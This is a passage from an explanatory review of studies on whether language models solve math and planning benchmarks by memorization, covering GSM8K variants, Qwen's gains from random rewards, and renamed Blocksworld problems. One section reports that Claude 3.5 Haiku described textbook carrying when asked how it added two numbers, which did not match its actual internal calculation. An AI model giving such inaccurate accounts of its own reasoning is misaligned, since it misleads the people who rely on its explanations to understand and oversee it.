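Długosz and colleagues then tested the eight affected models with four other prompts. One reworded the solutions to the worked examples. Another divided each solution into what was given, what to find and how to solve it. In the other two, one plain and one structured, the model wrote a short Python program so that a computer did the arithmetic. The table shows the change in accuracy from originals to variants, in percentage points. Changes marked † were significant before correction.

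| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | Structured | Plain code | Structured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | −20.3† | −8.0† | −17.0† | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| gemma-2b | −7.0† | −10.1† | +2.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −7.6† | −0.2 | −0.8 | −4.4† | −2.9 |
| gemma-2-9b | −7.9† | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | −6.9† | −4.3 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −7.6† | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 | +0.9 |
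| gemma-7b-it | −8.2† | +0.6 | −0.7 | −6.4 | −2.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | −8.5† | −0.3 | −5.8 | +2.4 | −2.9 |

The clearest case is phi-2, which did much worse on the variants when it had to calculate in words, but not when Python did the calculation. Its main difficulty was probably arithmetic, since it could still work out which operations a changed problem required.

Długosz and colleagues suspect that gemma-2b has trouble tracking which number belongs to which object, because its drop in score on the variants vanished when the prompt listed the quantities first. The evidence is weak because most of the gap closed through a fall in the model's score on the originals, from 19 to 12 percent. Its score on the variants rose only from 12.0 to 14.5 percent.

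Llama-3-8B apparently struggled to follow an unfamiliar format while solving a problem. With the reworded and structured prompts, its accuracy on the original problems fell from 55 percent to 21 and 16 percent, and it often gave no answer at all. In these cases, the model's score on the variants is weak evidence of whether it can solve them.

Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation for the lower scores of gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B on the variants than patterns learned from the training data. Both models did significantly worse on the variants than on the originals only with the original prompt, whose worked examples are widely used, and the size of the numbers did not account for the drop. Mathstral's results fit this explanation well, because with the structured prompt its score on the originals fell from 82 to 78 percent while its score on the variants rose from 75.1 to 77.7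 percent. The case for gemma-2-9b is less clear, because rewording the examples changed its scores on both sets by only a point or two. The researchers also acknowledge that a model may just be very sensitive to the format of a prompt.

Some mistakes clearly don't come from memory. On Valeria's problem, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total of 238 from this, got −80, and concluded that the problem contained an error. A model reciting the answer to Sophie's problem would have given 14.

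All 20 models had open weights and fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent. Długosz and colleagues did not test OpenAI's models or the problem versions with extra or irrelevant clauses, so they have no evidence about those larger drops.

### Recent models and larger changes

Singh and colleagues tested 14 more recent models, including GPT-5.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five variants of each of the 100 problems. Accuracy averaged 2.4 points lower than on the originals, with drops ranging from 0.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 5.2 for GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort. The drop was statistically significant for seven models, without correcting for the number of tests. Larger numbers and faulty questions could explain some of the drop. A single faulty template can lower a model's accuracy by a whole point, and the template about fish may be faulty.

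Newer models have replaced most of those tested, but even these results give little support to the idea that leading models solve GSM8K mainly by remembering its names and numbers.

*GSM-SEM* also makes a harder test by changing the story and keeping the numbers. For example, a plague that infects people might become a rumor that spreads. Language models write the new versions, sometimes from the original problem and sometimes from its solution alone. Automatic checks remove versions that change the numbers, do not fit the answer or stay too close to the original, and people review the rest. The answer should stay the same, so nobody has to compute a new one. But a model that recognizes the problem can still give the memorized answer, so this method rules out memorization less well than a numerical template does.

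The researchers also made the test harder by filtering the new questions. They gave each one to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. If all three models solved a question, the filter kept it only if its similarity to the original was within a certain band. The strictest setting removed every question that all three solved.

| Filter | Rewritten GSM8K questions | Average drop | Rewritten GSM-Symbolic questions | Average drop |
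|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 685 | 2.3 | 2,525 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 300 | 4.0 | 1,150 | 8.3 |
| Strictest | 111 | 12.0 | 391 | 26.2 |

Drops are in percentage points from the original GSM8K questions. They grew steeply as the filter became stricter, but the filter selects for difficulty. The strictest setting kept only questions that at least one of the three models had failed, and such questions are more likely to be hard for other language models. A stricter setting also does not mean a larger change in meaning, because the medium setting removed easy questions that were very similar to the original as well as ones that were very different from it.

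The unfiltered results are a fairer comparison. Changing the story lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, about as much as changing the names and numbers, and changing all three lowered it by 4.0. Paraphrasing lowered it by 1.2 points, which was not significant for any model. Singh and colleagues also report that accuracy generally fell as the questions became less similar to the originals, which is better evidence that larger changes in meaning hurt performance.

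The larger changes sometimes made a problem harder or easier. In one version of a shopping problem, Arjun has $1,100, spends all but $11, and buys items at $0.25 and $1.00. In another, Priya's items cost 25 and 100 cents, and her change is 1 percent of the money. The second version requires converting cents to dollars and working out the percentage. It also says that Priya "spent" the full $1,100, which is confusing because she gets change. Models often failed on such versions. Other rewrites made a question easier, for instance by stating that a month has four weeks when the original left this unclear. The reviewers judged whether each question made sense and kept the right numbers and answer, but this does not show that it was as hard as the original.

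Singh and colleagues also applied the method to three other benchmarks, using two models. Accuracy fell by about 5 points on questions from BIG-Bench Hard, released in 2022, but did not fall overall on the two newer benchmarks. The researchers suggest that the older questions were more likely to have been memorized. But one of their sample rewrites for BIG-Bench Hard has no correct option. It describes a restaurant with a happy hour from 2pm to 5pm and dinner from 5pm to 10pm, and the answer key gives their combined hours as 2pm to 8pm. If other rewrites have similar faults, accuracy would fall even without memorization.

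One response does look like a memory of the original problem. In this GSM8K problem, some of a peach drink that is four-sixths water spills, and the rest is mixed with a grape drink. A rewrite changed the peach drink to 60 percent water, and the reviewers rejected it because the answer no longer fit. Llama-4-Maverick still multiplied the remaining nine liters of peach drink by two-thirds and got the original answer of 14. The rewrite did not mention two-thirds, so the fraction probably came from the model's training data.

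### When the training data contains near-duplicates

Valeria's exact problem was probably not in the training data before Mirzadeh and colleagues published it, so an earlier model that solves it has probably not memorized the answer. But the data may well contain paraphrases and translations of Sophie's problem, or the same story with other numbers. Researchers call this soft contamination. A filter that searches for exact copies of test questions will miss many of these variants, and so will the test that shuffles a benchmark's order.

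A model that has practiced on many such problems could learn to add the first three numbers and subtract their sum from the fourth. This would be a learned algorithm, because it works for any numbers, but it would apply only to a narrow class of problems. It would help equally with Sophie's problem and Valeria's, so comparing the two scores cannot detect soft contamination. A model whose score does not drop may still have reached that score through practice on near-duplicates.

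The experiments by Yao and colleagues and in *LeakScale* showed that exposure to test material can still raise a model's score after translation or renaming. But the answers stayed the same in both experiments, whereas a GSM-Symbolic variant usually has a new answer.

An experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of practice with new numbers. They trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions from 50 templates with one extra clause, then tested it on questions from different templates. It improved slightly on questions with one extra clause and got worse on those with two. The training evidently helped the model with similar questions but didn't teach it a method that worked on longer ones. The experiment used only one small model, and a larger one might have learned more.

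GSM1k reduces the risk that a model was trained on the same story, but its problems were written to resemble those in GSM8K, so training on that kind of problem still helps. To find out how far a model's method generalizes, researchers need problems whose solutions have an unfamiliar structure. Such problems tend to be harder, which makes failures on them more difficult to interpret.

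## Random arithmetic and the unexplained gains of Qwen models

An arithmetic expression generated by a program has no story for a model to recognize. In 2025, researchers used such expressions to investigate a strange training result from *Spurious Rewards*. In that paper, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by rewarding right answers. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 29.1 percentage points from 49.4 percent. When they assigned the rewards by coin toss instead, the score still rose by 21.4 points. Llama models mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse.

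One suspected cause was contamination. If Qwen had memorized the test questions, even meaningless training might make it recall the answers, and the gain should disappear on questions it could not have memorized.

### Training with a coin toss

The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives it a reward *r* of 1 or 0. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used version, then computes each answer's advantage over the others in its group,

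*A* = (*r* − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the tokens in the other answers. If 4 of 16 answers receive a reward, each of the four has an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others has about −0.6.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of programs that sometimes reward the wrong answers. A simple measure of such a program's quality is

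*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers it rewards) − (share of right answers it rejects)

A perfect checker has a *J* of 1, a coin toss has 0, and a checker that rewards only wrong answers has −1. In theory, a model learns when *J* is positive, drifts when it is zero and collapses when it is negative. A coin toss carries no information about which answers are right, so Qwen's gain must have come from something already in the model, the prompts or the training method.

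### Completing a question from its beginning

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first checked whether Qwen had memorized the test. The researchers cut off each question partway and let the model continue. One problem asks how many whole numbers *n* above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given only the opening words, Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest of the question and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

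The table shows what happened when the models saw the first 60 percent of each question. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Llama3.1-8B, rest reproduced exactly | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rest reproduced exactly | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, right answer | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, right answer from the full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 3.8 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 72.2 |
| AMC | 83 | 0 | 42.2 | 43.4 | 53.0 |
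| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 14.7 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

AIME 2025 and the version of LiveMathBench in the table both appeared after Qwen2.5. The contrast between them and the older competitions is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's training data.

Models can guess some question endings and answers, but not nearly often enough to explain Qwen's results. Llama3.1-8B completed 17.8 percent of MATH-500 questions exactly when given 80 percent of each question. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, got 15.0 percent of the answers right from 60 percent of the question.

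A low completion rate is weaker evidence that a model has not memorized a test. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question, Qwen3-14B-Base, a later model, completed 43.6 percent of the questions exactly. Qwen3-14B, the version with further training, completed only 7.4 percent. The further training may have changed how the model continues a text without erasing what it had stored.

### Generating the expressions

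The audit showed memorization, but not that memorization caused the gain from random rewards. To test this, Wu and colleagues created RandomCalculation. Its building blocks are whole numbers from 0 to 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To write an expression with *n* steps, a program picks two shorter expressions whose steps add up to *n* − 1 and joins them in random order with a random arithmetic operation. There are 20 sets of 1,000 problems, from one step to 20. One of the five-step problems is

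45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592

where each fraction, square or cube counts as a single number. Even with whole numbers only and one arrangement of brackets, there are 101⁶ × 4⁵, or about 10¹⁵, five-step expressions. As with twelve-digit addition, stored answers cannot explain success on a random sample.

Before any further training, the Qwen models became consistently less accurate as the number of steps grew when the prompt used the chat template, a fixed set of markers around the user's message and the model's reply. Without the template, accuracy peaked at three steps and then declined gradually. A procedure with some chance of error at each step would be expected to become less accurate as steps are added, but this does not explain why the models were more accurate at three steps than at one.

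Answers with many decimals are almost impossible to match exactly, so a reward of 1 or 0 would nearly always be 0. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the usual correct reward with a graded one,

*r* = 1 − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

where *a* is the model's answer and *b* the right one. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to |*b*| to avoid dividing by zero.) They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on the remaining 300, then repeated the experiment with ten-step problems.

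With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced at most a small gain on five-step problems, which the researchers attribute to learning the answer format. That gain faded on ten-step problems. With inverted rewards, which favored wrong answers, performance collapsed. *J* predicts this pattern. Results for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct were similar, except that even correct rewards did not take it past the untrained model's best of 16.

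### What the experiment controls

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. They argue that if Qwen's mathematical ability were the cause, random rewards should also have worked on the new problems. The experiment keeps the model and the training algorithm the same, and the success of correct rewards shows that the model could learn the new task. But the new problems differ from MATH-500 in many ways besides the chance that the model had memorized them.

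| | MATH-500 experiment | RandomCalculation experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Competition problems in words and symbols | Bare expressions |
| Training problems | A large collection of other competition problems | 700 expressions of the same kind as the test |
| Typical answer | Short and exact, such as 7 | A long decimal |
| Correct reward | 1 or 0 | Graded by closeness |
| Reported result | Share of right answers | Average reward |

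Because of the last two differences, the results measure how close the answers are, whereas a MATH-500 score counts only correct answers. In the five-step example above, a model that left out the awkward middle term and answered 8586 would get a reward of 0.9998. An answer of 8500, about 1 percent off, would get 0.495.

Before the training, Qwen was also more confident on MATH-500, where it gave the digits of its answers high probabilities, than on ten-step expressions, where the probabilities were more spread out and typically around 0.5. If random rewards mainly strengthen a model's existing tendencies, they would help on MATH-500 and do little on long calculations, whether the model's confidence came from memory or from skill. A better control would match difficulty by using new problems of the same kind as MATH-500 that are about as easy for the model.

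Shao and colleagues found that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 questions from AIME, a yearly American mathematics competition. On the 2025 questions, which were written after the model's training data was collected, rewards other than correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This supports contamination as an explanation, but each year has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, and the 2025 set may have been harder.

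Wu and colleagues also compared the model's responses before and after training, using a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. With random rewards, the similarity was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on random arithmetic, a difference they interpret as a sign of memory retrieval. But with correct rewards, it was 0.56 on MATH-500 and about 0.2 on random arithmetic, so most of the gap seems to come from the type of problem rather than the reward.

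### A starting score that was too low

The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B could do much better on MATH-500 than its starting score suggested. Wu and colleagues found that it scored 50.6 percent with the chat template and 72.2 percent without it. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training with random rewards raised the model's score from 49.4 to 70.8 percent, about what the untrained model scored without the template. Training with correct rewards raised it to 78.5 percent.

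Other small changes to the prompt helped. Starting the model's response with a sentence about solving the problem in Python raised its score to 64.4 percent. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post on the same research, reports a gain of 19.4 percent from a prompt that had nothing to do with the task. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if researchers claim reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt.

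Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, showed how much format mattered by rewarding answers for correct formatting alone, whether or not they were right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 50.8 to 72.6 percent on MATH-500, compared with 74.6 percent when they rewarded right answers. A Llama model with extra mathematical training rose from 31.0 to 59.0 percent, compared with 64.6 percent.

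Random rewards do not favor any format, so it is still unclear why they helped. But the gains did not require Qwen to learn any mathematics, only to stop responding in a way that worked poorly for it. The template also suppressed recall. Given 60 percent of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly 53.6 percent of the time without the template and 20.2 percent with it. A better format could therefore have brought out memorized answers, mathematical skill or both.

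### Clipping

Shao and colleagues suggested that the training algorithm, GRPO, favors whatever the model already tends to do. GRPO usually includes a clipping rule, which stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it exceeds, say, 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.05 reaches this limit at 0.06, but a token at 0.85 never reaches it, because its probability would have to rise to 1.02. Random rewards raise and lower the probabilities of all tokens by chance, but clipping may give likely tokens a slight advantage.

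Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its responses to MATH-500, although it had no way to run the code. Those responses were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for responses without code. During training with random rewards, the share of responses containing code eventually reached 95.6 percent.

This habit is hard to classify as either skill or memory. Shao and colleagues report that the model still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it was not just repeating memorized answers. When they rewrote the problems with a different story, it stopped using code. The method seems to work for many numbers but depend on familiar wording.

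The evidence on clipping conflicts. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although individual runs sometimes improved by chance. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model and found that runs without clipping often improved, while runs with it could get worse. Results varied so much between runs that either group's sample may have been misleading.

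Chen and colleagues also calculate that the rest of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. But that larger part averages to zero under random rewards, so a small push from clipping in a constant direction could still add up over many steps and explain the gains.

### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because fewer of their answers are wrong, and so fewer wrong answers get a reward by chance. If *c* of the *G* answers to a question are right, they define the damage as the learning signal that the right answers lose when random rewards replace correct ones. On average it is

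expected damage = *c*(*G* − *c*) / *G*

With 16 answers, the damage is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if either 14 or only 2 are right. In every case it equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have given, so on average nothing is left for the model to learn from. The formula helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

Their experiments are more persuasive. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model also improved on MATH-500 with random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less. However, Chen and colleagues say the models that the Llama model was built from also show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so memorized answers could still explain its gain.

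### The dispute in late 2026

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memory retrieval inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As training with incorrect rewards went on, the model got better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 questions but worse at predicting the full text. Llama and OLMo models got worse at both. In the Qwen model, the researchers traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20, where strengthening or weakening certain neurons raised or lowered scores on the contaminated questions.

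Part of this argument is circular. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so their method would count any other kind of improvement as memorization. They also chose MinervaMath as a contaminated benchmark because scores on it changed so much. In the truncation audit, Qwen completed only 0.4 percent of MinervaMath questions, so a large gain on that benchmark is better evidence that something besides memorized questions contributes.

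Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that random rewards can improve a model's score on synthetic problems. They trained snapshots of OLMo-2-7B, a model with public training data, on generated arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K. A snapshot from the end of the main training stage initially scored 2.5 percent. Correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. A snapshot from early in the next stage, which used more selective and task-focused text, initially scored 13.5 percent, and random rewards raised its score by an average of 26.8 points.

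This result makes it unlikely that memorized test answers explain all such gains. Practice on similar problems remains a possible explanation, because the task-focused text may have contained many of them. The effect was also unreliable. Four of the eight runs from that snapshot ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent and accounted for nearly all of the average gain. Across 12 snapshots from the later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

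Mao and colleagues then tested whether the quality of a model's own answers explains its gains. They trained two snapshots on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier snapshot, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When they came from the later snapshot, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. Both snapshots had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

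In another experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens. One snapshot started at 20.5 percent on ordinary test problems. When the training prompts kept the instruction to solve a math problem, its best run out of 32 ended at 68.5 percent. When the whole prompt was random tokens, it never scored above 23 percent. The model apparently needed a reminder of the type of task, but not an actual problem. The researchers chose the best run by its test score, so 68.5 percent shows only what is possible.

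The choice of training prompts may also affect whether random rewards help. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they can help when all the prompts are mathematical and the model already favors the right answers. With a broad mix of prompts, random rewards made the model's output more random and its performance worse. But the mathematical set had 100 prompts and the broad one 10,000, so the sets differed in size as well as variety.

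In all of these explanations, random rewards bring out something the model could already do, such as recalling an answer, writing code or using a suitable format. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation and state that the large gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. It is still unclear why random rewards so often push Qwen in a helpful direction. Contamination is well established for MATH-500 and probably contributed to the gains there, but the comparison with random arithmetic cannot show how much.

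### Rules of thumb inside the models

The gains from correct rewards on RandomCalculation are easier to interpret, because a model that does well on new expressions must have some general way of calculating, though not necessarily the method taught in schools.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B and several other models solve short problems with two numbers. They found a small set of important neurons, each of which responds to a simple numerical pattern and raises the logits of the answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one neuron might raise the logits of every number from 150 to 180, and another those of every number that ends in 8. No single neuron determines the answer, but more of them raise the logit of 158 than that of any other number.

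These rules of thumb together explained most of the models' accuracy. Disabling the neurons whose rules applied to a problem reduced accuracy on it more than disabling other neurons did. In a model with public training snapshots, the same mechanism was already the main source of accuracy early in training. The researchers conclude that the models rely neither on a robust algorithm nor on memorized sums.

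The AI company Anthropic found a related method in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum at around 92. Another works out that the sum ends in 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95, with no step that carries a 1. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the usual method of carrying, which did not match its actual calculation.

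This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. A model that could estimate any two-digit sum that closely would have a learned algorithm for all of them, though not the textbook method of column addition. Testing it on random two-digit sums would not show which of the two methods it used. For twelve-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be within 5 of a sum of up to two trillion, so the model would need some other method.

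The last-digit rule also appeared in natural text. The component that handles numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted a journal's year of publication from its volume number, a calculation the text never spells out. This is a good sign that the mechanism is not limited to artificial sums. But Anthropic's tracing relies on a simplified substitute for the model, and the researchers say it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

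In RandomCalculation, the model writes out its intermediate steps, so its text shows the order of operations, but each single calculation happens inside the network. Wu and colleagues suggest that correct rewards helped Qwen extend its accurate single-step arithmetic to longer problems. If so, the training may have improved how the model links steps, while the individual calculations still depended on rules of thumb.

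## Planning problems with the words replaced

Planning problems allow a closer comparison than random arithmetic and competition mathematics, which differ in so many ways that a gap in a model's scores between them is hard to attribute to memory. A planning problem asks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Researchers can replace every meaningful word in the problem without changing which sequences work, so any systematic change in a model's score must come from the words.

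### One plan in two vocabularies

Blocksworld is a classic planning problem in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it from one. It holds one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three blocks. Block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on C and B on A. The accompanying table lists the six actions that achieve this, first in ordinary words and then with those words replaced.

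| Step | Ordinary words | Replacement words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 4 | Stack A on C | Overcome A from C |
| 5 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| 6 | Stack B on A | Overcome B from A |

The disguise also replaces the relations. "Clear" becomes "province", "on the table" becomes "planet", "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony", "holding" becomes "pain" and "is on top of" becomes "craves". The goal is now that A craves C and B craves A. Researchers call this version Mystery Blocksworld. The prompt states all the rules in the new words, so a solver does not have to guess what the words stand for.

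A short argument shows that the disguise leaves the problem intact. A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), which must all be true beforehand, a set add(*a*) of facts that it makes true, and a set del(*a*) of facts that it makes false. If pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, the action leads to the state

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

which is *s* without the deleted facts and with the added ones. Renaming swaps each name for a new one everywhere, and no two names become the same. Every step therefore has an exact counterpart, and a plan works in one vocabulary if and only if its translation works in the other.

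The idea is older than language models. In 1998, Drew McDermott put problems disguised with new names into the International Planning Competition to check that the competing programs did not depend on particular domains. A conventional planning program only matches symbols, so changing the names does not affect it.

### Early failures on Mystery Blocksworld

Replacing the words sharply lowered the scores of early language models. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks. It solved 210 in ordinary words, 1 in the misleading words above and none when random strings replaced the names. With a worked example in the prompt, it solved 206, 26 and 12. The researchers argued that a model that could reason should still solve the problems after the names changed, and concluded that GPT-4's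 successes probably came from pattern matching.

When a checking program sent GPT-4's errors back to it for up to 15 rounds, the model repaired 41 of 50 failed plans when the problems used ordinary words, but only 5 of 50 in Mystery Blocksworld.

For comparison, 39 of 50 people found a valid plan. But their problems used ordinary words, so we can't tell from this result how much replacing the words would slow down or confuse someone who can plan. That makes it hard to say how robust a competent solver should be to the change.

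In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), the best ordinary model solved 62.6 percent of the problems in everyday words, but no ordinary model reached 5 percent on Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces those words with misleading ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8 percent with everyday words, 52.8 percent with misleading words and 37.3 percent with random strings. The prompt with random strings was also more formal, so the change of names may not fully explain the drop from 52.8 to 37.3 percent.

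In the same study, GPT-4 received a translation of the strange words back into ordinary ones. Its score rose only to 10 percent, far below its 35 percent on the original problems. The lack of a translation therefore accounted for only part of its difficulty. GPT-4 was also bad at applying the translation throughout a plan.

*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a language model that was trained to write plans but solved none of the renamed Blocksworld problems. It tended to ignore the new vocabulary and answer with actions from the original Blocksworld, which looks very much like reliance on memorized statistics.

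### Current models on new problems

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) tested much stronger models on much larger problems. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some tasks needed plans of several hundred steps. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program checked every plan. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, relations and objects.

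The table gives the number of tasks solved, first with ordinary names and then with random ones.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | 19 → 3 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | 5 → 0 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 10 → 0 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | 16 → 9 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 33 → 28 |
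| Miconic (running an elevator) | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | 27 → 14 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | 9 → 5 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | 38 → 34 |
| Total of 360 | 245 → 231 | 205 → 152 | 157 → 93 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6 percent fewer tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, GPT-5 26 percent fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41 percent fewer. The strongest conventional planner, a winner of the 2023 competition, solved 234 tasks with either kind of name. Gemini beat it with ordinary names and nearly matched it with random ones, though the planner needed only one processor. GPT-4.1, an older model, solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with random ones.

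Small differences in the table mean little, because each model tried each task only once. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total loss of 14 could therefore be partly due to chance. The larger losses of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are much harder to explain by chance, because they occurred in every domain.

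Gemini's written reasoning also shows how it solved some of the tasks. In Blocksworld, it often moved every block to the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. Moving a block to the table takes at most two actions and putting it in place takes at most two more, so this method solves any problem with *n* blocks in at most 4*n* actions. The method is fully a learned algorithm, although a well-known one that surely appeared in the model's training data. The plans are longer than necessary, but the test accepted any valid plan.

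### Recognition of the disguised task

A model may recognize a familiar problem even after its names have been replaced. It could then translate the problem back and use whatever it learned about the original in training, which would make replacing the names a weaker test.

Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport after the words were replaced, but never identified the other four domains. For example, when given a grid of meaningless strings in which one thing pushed others, it wrote that the problem was Sokoban.

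Replacing the words with meaningless names lowered Gemini's total by seven tasks both in the four domains it identified (from 104 to 97) and in the four it did not (from 141 to 134). If recognition explained Gemini's success, the model should have done much worse in the domains it did not identify. Recognition may have helped with particular tasks, but Gemini evidently did not need it to plan with meaningless names.

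A model can use a resemblance without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so "never identified" means only "never named". The unidentified domains also include Spanner, where Gemini solved nearly every task in both versions, so the test could show little difference between them.

The other two models lost most in the four domains that Gemini identified. GPT-5's total in those domains fell by 41 percent, compared with 17 percent in the other four, and DeepSeek-R1's fell by 76 percent, compared with 24. Perhaps familiar names help most in these domains, and Gemini made up for losing the names by recognizing the problems. But these domains were also harder for both models to begin with, and replacing the words may hurt performance more on hard tasks. Corrêa and colleagues looked for recognition only in Gemini's reasoning, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

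### Some replacement words are much worse than others

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested how the choice of replacement words affects QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They used 300 four-block problems and 15 sets of replacement words, and later added five more sets. The model solved 96 percent of the problems when they were written in ordinary words. Its accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 percent across the original 15 sets, excluding one made of random strings.

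| Pick up | Put down | Stack | Unstack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plant | harvest | nurture | prune | 5 |
| release | grasp | separate | combine | 7 |
| prosecute | acquit | testify | appeal | 14 |
| chop | serve | season | taste | 27 |
| flixate | grample | chonder | sprill | 29 |
| attack | succumb | overcome | feast | 33 |
| illuminate | silence | distill | divest | 47 |
| tltezi | jchntg | deesdu | xavirm | 65 |

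Every row describes the same problems with the same solutions. Testing QwQ-32B with only the gardening words would suggest that it can hardly plan at all, while testing it with only the random strings would suggest that it plans fairly well. A single disguised version is therefore a poor basis for estimating a model's ability.

The researchers suggest that words are most harmful when they belong together, as in gardening or a trial, because the model has trouble ignoring the familiar situation they describe. The cooking words fit this explanation less well, since the model scored 27 percent with them. The second row may show interference more directly. Its words mean roughly the opposite of what they stand for, with "release" for picking up, "grasp" for putting down, and "occupied" for a clear block. The model scored 7 percent on this set and 29 percent on the invented words, which have no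 meaning that could interfere.

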